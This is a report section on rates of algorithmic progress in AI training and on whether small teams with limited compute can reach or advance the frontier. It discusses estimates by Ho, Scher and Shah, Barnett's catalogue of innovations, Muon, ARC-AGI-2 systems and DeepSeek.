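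The figure of six depends heavily on *k*. LLaMA 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly saving of 4×, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. Each generation has only four models, so the plausible range is 1× to 50×. The method also assumes *k* is the same for small and large runs, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs.

The sixfold estimate is based on leading models and leaves out distilled ones, so it is closer to a measure of progress at the frontier than of catch-up. Ho and colleagues found 9× when they looked instead at the models that got the most out of their compute. In an appendix, they measured catch-up directly by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The savings ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but they considered this method unreliable.

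### Scher's estimate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the direct method to a larger set of models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that advocates an international halt to frontier AI development. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took training compute from Epoch AI. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them.

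The rate at which the compute needed fell varied widely by score. For a score of 20, which GPT-4 reached first, it fell about 9× a year, through eight successive record holders. For a score of 30 it fell 17× a year, for 45 about 30,000×, and for 50 only 2×, based on just two models. The median across the levels was 16× a year. Scher's weighted average, which gave more weight to levels with better data, was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

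Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall roughly 40-fold a year, though the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

Scher was not fully confident in his headline estimate. After weighing it against earlier work, he expected catch-up progress of about 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 200×.

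### Shah's objections and the two forecasts

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged the estimate in a public exchange with Scher. He first attributed it to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up to such models is easy, and Shah thought it should not be grouped with catching up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

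Grok 3 does distort one of the lines. It was the first model to score 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with an estimated tenth of the compute, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. But when Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models driving the result. He still found it telling that removing essentially one data point could move the average that far, and said he preferred the median.

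Even with only the most trusted compute estimates, the yearly savings in compute ranged from 1.2× to 19,400×, and Shah also took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said most levels still showed savings well above the 3× he had previously believed.

Shah's other objections were about the benchmark scores. Developers of later models may have optimized more for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. Scher accepted the first two objections. He thought the third mattered less, since the cost of running a model is usually small next to the budget of anyone who wants to do serious harm with it. Shah disagreed, because tasks at the edge of what models can do are expensive to run.

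Their views ended up close. Shah accepted that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and both made forecasts starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index when DeepSeek released it on 29 September 2025, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They predicted the least training compute a model would need to score 65 a year later.

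| Forecaster | Compute by 29 September 2026 | 80% interval | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | 13× |

The date has passed, but the forecasts are hard to check because that requires a compute estimate for every small model that might qualify. It also requires scores on the index as it stood in 2025, and Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks.

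In Epoch AI's data, Qwen 3.5 Flash came within two points on the ECI of DeepSeek-V3.2, the successor to the experimental model. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but the model is only slightly larger than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. If Alibaba used a similar amount, the compute needed to reach that level fell about sixfold in five months, which would already be within Shah's interval. This doesn't settle the forecast, since Alibaba may have trained the newer model for much longer.

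### A sceptical reading of the trend

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, argues that even 3× a year overstates how fast training methods improve. Because Transformers save more compute in larger runs, the one-time switch to them looks like continuing progress as runs grow. Excluding the Transformer itself and better choices of its settings, the post estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data and distillation would account for much of the rest.

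OpenAI spent about $43,000 on compute to train GPT-2, and Karpathy spent $73 to reach the same level with nanochat, about 600 times less. In his post, Karpathy suggests that 6× of the saving came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data, though this split is a guess. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100× in seven years, or a little under 2× a year. The comparison covers only two models, both far below today's frontier.

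This matters more for explaining progress than for predicting who can reach a given level, because a follower who uses better data or a stronger teacher still saves compute. But the sceptical account suggests that much of the fast catch-up rate comes from sources a leader can influence, such as access to its models, rather than from methods that keep improving by themselves.

### From GPT-5 to sixteen chips

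The disagreement over rates makes a large difference to estimates of when a small group could train a model as capable as GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. About 80 H100s could complete 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year at 40% use, which is 66 times less. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait until that run is enough is ln 66 / ln *r* years. Sixteen H100s could complete about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, costing about $280,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and the required compute would have to fall by a factor of 330. For a small team with a thousand H100s for four months, it would have to fall by a factor of only about 17.

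| Yearly saving | Basis | 1,000 H100s for four months (4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | 80 H100s for a year (10<sup>24</sup>) | 16 H100s for a year (2 × 10<sup>23</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 6× | Ho, leading models | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 20× | Scher's own expectation | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |

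Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, a run on sixteen chips would reach its level in the summer of 2027 at 20× a year and in late 2030 at 3×. A threefold error in the estimate for GPT-5 would move these dates by a year at the slow rate but by three months at the fastest. The table covers only the final run. It leaves out the experiments, the people and the time the run takes, and it assumes that the team knows the efficient recipe.

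Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, just above GPT-5. If K2.6 took about as much compute as K2.5, the compute needed to reach GPT-5's level fell elevenfold in eight and a half months, or around 30× a year. This is rough support for the faster rates, at least for a company that can learn from the leaders' models.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the same range of 3× to 60× a year. It warns that as training requires less compute, developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

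### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help the leaders as well as the followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance over time, so those who spend heavily can go further. The paper's measure of efficiency includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

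In the GPT-5 example, with savings of 20× a year, the access effect lets a team with sixteen chips reach GPT-5's level after 1.9 years. If the savings carry over to large runs, the performance effect over the same period makes a new run of GPT-5's size equivalent to a run of about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with 2025 methods. Both the team and the leader then get 330 times as much from their compute, so the leader's proportional lead is unchanged.

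Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. They expect this advantage to shrink where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further efficiency and others catch up. Leaders have also widened the gap by raising their spending faster than others and by keeping some of their methods secret.

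The Rosetta Stone figures give a rough estimate of how many months a compute gap puts a follower behind. With a *k* of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should trail by about eight months. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai trail by only four to six months on the ECI, which may be because they copy from the leaders or train towards benchmarks. A small team with a hundredth of the compute should trail by about 17 months, or between 12 and 20 given the range of *k*. This assumes methods and data as good as the leaders', which few small teams have.

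### Rates from a period of constant releases

Researchers measured all of these lags and rates while leaders kept advancing and releasing models. Scher deliberately includes distilled models because developers will by default use existing models to train later ones, so his rate includes whatever followers gained from better teacher models, which arrived every few months. A lag of four months likewise describes followers who could see, buy and sometimes download what the leaders had just made.

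In these data, frontier progress came closest to pausing between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-preview in September 2024. The top ECI score had risen only from 126 to 130 by June 2024, and open-weight models briefly matched the leaders that July. Even then, OpenAI was releasing cheaper and faster versions of GPT-4, and anyone could pay for their answers and train on them.

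## Advances that small teams have made

Copying a recipe, distilling a model and guessing at a secret method all depend on another lab having gone first. Small teams have also invented their own methods, some of which are now used in the largest models.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates how much computing power such innovations take. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, including those carried over from earlier models in each family. He chose these two because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

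For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips. For example, the eight Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The whole machine was about a twelfth as fast as a single H100.

Barnett then found that a cap at the training compute of GPT-2 and a cap of eight H100s would each have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Nine needed almost no training compute. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so a developer can check them in a few training steps, but they can still need many chips at once. One method for splitting a model across a cluster used a negligible number of FLOP, but its developers tested it on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

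The largest entry by compute, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in eleven days, and no entry used faster hardware than that. A small team at the upper limit could therefore have run every experiment for which Barnett found figures.

The computing requirements are rising, however. Among the innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The computing available per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the whole increase. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a thousand H100s, and a small team would then be unable to develop about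 half of new methods.

Barnett's totals understate the compute the inventors used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. He also left out later tests at larger scale, innovations inside closed laboratories and all of post-training. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so an invention could have needed less than its authors used. Hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 innovations, including the Chinchilla study and DeepSeek's MLA. Of the other 23, 14 fit within eight H100s. If none of the 13 without figures did, the share that fit would be 39% instead of about half.

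An experiment that needs little compute also isn't necessarily the work of a small team. Barnett classifies only seven of the 36 innovations as academic and the other 29 as industrial. Noam Shazeer alone wrote the paper that introduced SwiGLU, a change to the network's layers that Meta used in Llama 3, and his tests needed hardware about as fast as one and a half H100s. But Shazeer worked at Google, where he had already helped to invent the Transformer. A few people with a few chips can evidently develop a method that matters, though most of those who did had a company's support.

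### Methods that larger companies adopted

Several methods did start outside the leading companies.

| Method | Inventors | Hardware for the first experiments | Large models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings (2021) | Six authors, from a Chinese company | About one H100 | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Five researchers at American universities | About two and a half H100s | Llama 3 |
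| Direct preference optimisation (2023) | Six researchers at Stanford University | – | Llama 3 |
| Muon (2024) | Seven authors, through a public contest | Eight H100s per contest run | Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 |

A Transformer relies on attention, a step that compares each token with the others in the text. Attention ignores word order unless developers add information about each token's position. Jianlin Su and his colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology did this by rotating the vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for the tokens. If each position adds 10 degrees, the fifth token turns by 50 degrees and the eighth by 80, so they are 30 degrees apart. The tokens at positions 105 and 108 are also 30 degrees apart. The effect of position on the comparison therefore depends only on the distance between two tokens.

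Barnett estimates that the experiments took 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or less than three days on one H100. Meta later adjusted the rotation for longer texts and used about a hundred times as much compute in its tests.

FlashAttention makes attention faster without changing the result. In a text of 8,000 tokens, attention compares 64 million pairs. Older software wrote the whole table of comparisons to a chip's large but slow memory and then read it back. Tri Dao and his colleagues divided the table into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory and kept only running totals. Their experiments would have taken one H100 about 18 days. They could build on a memory-saving version of attention that two Google researchers had published about five months earlier.

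Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a post-training method, so it isn't in Barnett's catalogue. Developers used to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both steps with one round of fine-tuning on the pairs, using this loss:

loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*p*<sub>good</sub> / *q*<sub>good</sub>) − ln(*p*<sub>bad</sub> / *q*<sub>bad</sub>)])

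Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, *q* is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and σ is the logistic function. *β* controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy. At the start *p* equals *q*, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, then with *β* = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The Stanford group tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Meta later used it to post-train its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters.

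### Muon, from a speed contest to Kimi K2

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers have long used AdamW, which two researchers in Germany introduced in 2017. Muon, a newer optimiser, came out of a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan ran on a modified version of Karpathy's NanoGPT code. Contestants had to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. By late 2025, many small improvements by different people had cut the record from 45 minutes to a little over two. Jordan described Muon in a blog post instead of a formal paper because he trusted speed records more than published results.

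The errors on each batch of text give a table of suggested changes for every weight matrix. In such a table, a few directions of change are usually much stronger than the rest. AdamW rescales each number separately, while Muon evens out the directions. It does so by repeatedly applying a formula that raises weak directions and keeps strong ones near 1:

*f*(*x*) = 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*<sup>3</sup> + 2.0315*x*<sup>5</sup>

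Suppose three directions have strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. After five rounds they are 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70. The weakest direction now has almost as much influence as the strongest.

According to PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, Muon sped up training in the contest by 35% compared with AdamW. According to Muon's project page, a model trained with Muon reached the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute.

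Moonshot then tried Muon on larger models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that Muon's advantage shrank as models and datasets grew. Some weights became too large over a long run, so the team added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The size of Muon's changes also depended on the shape of the matrix. A matrix with four times as many columns as rows moved only half as far per step as a square one with the same number of rows. The team therefore multiplied each change by the square root of the matrix's longer side. Su, who invented rotary embeddings, was by then working at Moonshot and was one of the paper's 28 authors.

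With both fixes, Muon reached the same accuracy as AdamW with about 52% of the FLOP. Liu and colleagues measured this on five models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon and an otherwise identical model with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored higher on a programming test (37.2% against 29.3%) and on competition mathematics (19.8% against 16.1%). It was level on MMLU and slightly worse on a set of reasoning tasks.

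Moonshot used MuonClip, a variant of the Muon optimiser, to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

Muon also has weaknesses. In small experiments, *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon progresses rapidly early in training and more slowly later. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Muon, it did worse than with AdamW on school mathematics (85.8% against 89.8%) and slightly worse on three other tests. Muon's savings come mainly in pretraining, so it helps Moonshot a great deal but does little for a small team that downloads a base model.

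### Record scores on other companies' models

An individual can also get the top score on a hard test without training a model. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule and has two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verifies scores on 120 unpublished puzzles.

On 3 February 2026, it announced a score of 72.9% for a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher. The best entry from a leading AI company, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, explains how the system solves a puzzle:

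1. It asks commercial models for up to 29 separate attempts. Eight treat the puzzle as text, ten as an image, and eleven write a program that transforms the grid. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Google's Gemini 3 makes seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. If the first eight largely agree, the system skips the rest.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts with their reasoning and names the two most likely answers. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer.
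3. A judge's first choice gets two points and the second choice gets one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

Land wanted judges instead of a simple vote because models often make the same mistake on hard puzzles. On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave the same wrong answer and eight gave another. Only one attempt was right, and the judges picked it. Judging solved seven more of the 167 test grids in the public set than choosing the most common answers would have.

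Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. But a full run on the 120 public puzzles cost about $2,400, which an individual could afford. Land ran the system only once on each set and gives no margin of error.

The commercial models largely determine what the system can solve. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 public grids. The judges chose correctly on 127 of these, and they combined wrong attempts into a right answer only once. Land also relied on AI models to help design and program the system. On the private puzzles, an OpenAI privacy setting stopped GPT-5.2 from running and correcting its programs, which he thinks partly explains why the system scored three points lower there than on the public set. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withdrew their models, the system could not run until Land found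 substitutes.

A contest on the website Kaggle gives some idea of how well small teams do without those models. Entrants had to work offline with limited hardware, but they could use open-weight models. ARC Prize (2025) reports that 1,455 teams took part and the best scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored much higher, at 37.6%, but cost $2.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the second team at 16.5% and the third at 12.6%. The winners, two Nvidia employees, used large amounts of synthetic data and improved on a method from the previous year's contest.

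Outside the contest, the lead changed hands several times in a few months.

| Date | System | Developer | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | Google | 45.1% |
| December 2025 | Refinement system using Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | 54.0% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 54.2% |
| 3 February 2026 | System using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Johan Land | 72.9% |
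| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | Google | 84.6% |

The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that the preview of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%, had themselves overtaken systems by two individuals, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang. Poetiq, a start-up, then built a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and evaluates them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported Poetiq's claim that it had beaten the average person's 60%, but the verified score was 54%. Land's paper describes that 54% as the score of a standalone Google model, although his table credits it to Poetiq.

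Land's lead over Google lasted only days. Models released after he submitted his system in December had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. He regards the method as his main contribution because others can apply it to stronger models, though he expects it to add less as the models improve. Later results suggest that such systems can still help. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists 97.9% for a system by Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one by the company Imbue, both above Deep Think. These may be the developers' own unverified figures.

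Outside developers still rely on the leading labs' models for ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the test. Nvidia took design ideas for its entry from VISTA, a system that uses either Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tiny models for one kind of puzzle

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in October 2025 as the sole author. She trained it from scratch, without relying on anyone else's model. It has 7 million parameters, almost 100,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-R1. The network has only two layers, but it goes over the same puzzle many times, updating a set of working notes and using them to correct a draft answer.

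In her tests, TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. R1 and most other language models of the time did worse. ARC Prize notes that the winning Kaggle entry included components that drew on TRM, so it was useful to other researchers almost at once.

TRM can only fill in grids. Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train separate versions for ARC puzzles, Sudoku and mazes, and none of them can answer a question in words or write a program. Language models that do worse on Sudoku can do both, along with many other tasks. TRM also lost its advantage on ARC two months later, when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Its main achievement was efficiency, since with 7 million parameters it reached scores that much larger models had struggled to reach. Nobody has shown that the same design can produce general ability with a similar reduction in size.

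### Which frontier small teams have moved

Small teams have advanced the frontier of AI methods. They introduced rotary embeddings, FlashAttention, DPO and Muon, all of which much larger companies adopted.

Small teams have also advanced the frontier in efficiency. The Muon optimizer nearly halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in Moonshot's tests, though Moonshot had to modify it to keep the saving in larger models. TRM also advanced efficiency, but only on grid puzzles.

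The case that small teams have advanced the capability frontier is much weaker. Land argues that his result shows how combining models can raise capability, and for a few days no other verified system matched its score. But he tested the system only on a puzzle test, which measures one skill. He suggests that the approach could also suit mathematical proofs, legal analysis and medical diagnosis. To lead in general capability, a system like his would have to beat the best single models across dozens of tests like those in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and no small team is known to have done that.

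No small team appears to have trained a model that led in general capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set every record on the Epoch index since GPT-4. The closest case is GPT-3, the most capable language model of 2020. Its core team was small enough to qualify as a small team, but OpenAI spent far more on compute than a small team could afford.

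## What separates a new method from a frontier model

Small groups invented rotary embeddings, FlashAttention and Muon, but larger companies put these methods into the strongest models. The inventors didn't have the hardware for a full-sized training run, and they had limited means of finding out whether an idea would still work at that scale.

### Who has held the record

In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores up to December 2025, thirteen models set a new high, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI made nine of them, Google three and Anthropic one. Of the other developers, xAI came closest with Grok 4, which scored 147.4 in July 2025, 1.3 points below OpenAI's o3-pro. The gap is within the margin of error, so xAI may have led for a few weeks, but it is one of the biggest spenders on compute.

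GPT-4 held the lead for about a year, and the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, gives the latest high as 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches that score, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*.

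The leaders also pay more for talent, so the record doesn't prove that compute is the reason. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, around twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for local prices. The stronger argument for compute comes from how training methods behave as runs grow.

### Savings that grow with the run

A method is scale-dependent if the proportion of compute it saves changes with the size of the run. In a hypothetical example, an old design needs ten times as much compute each time it halves its avoidable error, and a new design needs only five times as much. If both start at the same error with the same compute, the new design needs half as much compute as the old one after one halving, a quarter as much after two and 1/32 as much after five. A team that has only enough compute for the first halving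 would see a modest gain and might reasonably drop the idea.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in real networks. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's loss (its prediction error), treating that as the part no amount of training could remove, and fitted a curve to the most efficient runs of at least 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. They estimated the Transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels to be about 77-fold, somewhat above the 60-fold in Ho's 2024 study.

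Two other comparisons gave roughly the same result at every size. One compared Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, with SGD, a simpler optimiser. The other compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one without the later refinements. A small team could discover improvements of this kind, since they save about as much in a small run as in a big one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the study's overall rates for pretraining as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. Over five years, they compound to about 8× and 98×. Much of the difference presumably comes from one change, the switch to Transformers, but developers with large runs have still gained far more from the same years of research.

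### The University of Chicago study

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab that gives scale an even larger role. The team reviewed OpenAI's GPT models, variants of Google's BERT, Meta's LLaMA models and DeepSeek's models. It sorted the improvements into compute-independent methods, which help in small runs and keep helping in larger ones, and compute-dependent methods, which bring little benefit, or even do harm, until the run is large.

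The team then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. It measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without the method. Layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range), rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5×.

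Multi-query attention gave no gain in training. It saves memory, which hardly mattered for the small models of 2019, when researchers introduced it, but later developers used it in much larger models, including Google's PaLM. Josephson classes the Transformer as compute-dependent and cites gains of 10× to 50× for it. He estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains.

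That percentage is probably too high. Savings multiply, so a 50× method and the three small-scale methods together give 175×. Multiplied savings are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the small-scale methods account for about a quarter of the total. Josephson also acknowledges that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the conclusion depends heavily on one invention. The team tested at only one size and relied on the literature for the rest.

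The Transformer doesn't fit the team's definition very well either. In the experiment Epoch AI describes, it already cut compute about sixfold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which an H100 can do in one second. Its advantage grew with scale, but researchers with little hardware could see it.

### Finding a method and confirming it

This helps reconcile scale-dependence with Barnett's catalogue, in which about half of the 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett measured what inventors used to show that their methods worked, while the XLab study and Gundlach's group studied how much a method saves at different sizes. The Transformer fits both accounts, since its inventors used one machine with eight chips, and the companies that later trained enormous models saved the most from it.

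The catalogue also includes only methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It omits methods that looked promising in small experiments but failed in large ones, and nobody has counted those. Muon might have failed this way if Moonshot hadn't adapted it to larger models.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, disputes how much large experiments matter. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones and points out that progress hasn't slowed even though very few runs anywhere are frontier-sized. Josephson replies that leading companies now call an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s "small". He thinks experiments of that size probably give enough information to pick out promising methods.

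If Josephson is right about that, a small team with several hundred chips could run the same kind of experiment, but only one or two at a time, and most ideas fail. The leaders' advantage would then come more from how many experiments they can run than from the size of each one.

### What the experiments cost

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments, meaning training that didn't directly shape the weights of a released product. Other researchers have found a similar split at Chinese companies and for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Developers with very different budgets therefore seem to need several times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs.

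Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5's final training run took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. By the same ratio, the whole effort would have taken roughly ten times that. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 52 years to do that much computation.

A small team could test ideas in much smaller runs. A test at a hundredth of GPT-5's size would occupy the same thousand chips for 19 days, so the team could run 19 tests a year if it did nothing else. A test at a tenth of GPT-5's size would take more than six months.

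Companies that spend more can therefore try more ideas. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so if all three put the same share into research, it could run over ten experiments for every one of theirs. According to Ho, OpenAI's lead was even larger. Neither Chinese company is a small team, and a group with a thousand chips would be much further behind.

### DeepSeek as a test case

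DeepSeek is the best-known company that has tried to make up for scarce compute with new methods. It devised GRPO and MLA, which compresses the information attention keeps about earlier tokens. In V3 it combined MLA with lower-precision arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1-405B, which came out five months earlier. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 on the ECI, nine points more than Meta's model.

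DeepSeek was therefore well ahead of Meta in efficiency, but it has never led in capability. The table shows each DeepSeek model that set a new company record in Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025.

| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI | Leading model at the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | 2 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 142.3 | 3 |
| R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 141.7 | o3, 146.8 | 5 |
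| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 5 |

DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, did no better than the experimental version. By then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the record to 154.0, nine points higher. The first two gaps are within the margin of error. The later ones are larger, and they appeared after leading companies had also adopted reasoning training.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute and a lead of about seven months. Epoch AI's relation between compute and capability implies a similar lead of eight months. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be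 widening.

Inventing a method does little to close such a gap if everyone can use it, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Leaders can also copy one another quickly. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. Even if a company with little compute learned a new method instantly, it would still need a new training run, which might take three months.

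To take the lead with a hundredth of the leader's compute, a small team would need methods 100 times as efficient overall as the leader's, and it would have to keep them secret until it had trained a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading companies regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and very occasionally 10×. A 100× gain would take two of the 10× gains or about 25 of the 1.2× gains, and the leader would keep finding its own gains in the meantime.

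Ho doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to overcome a tenfold gap. His best example is reasoning training, which OpenAI developed with far more compute than DeepSeek had.

### Whether small runs could become more useful

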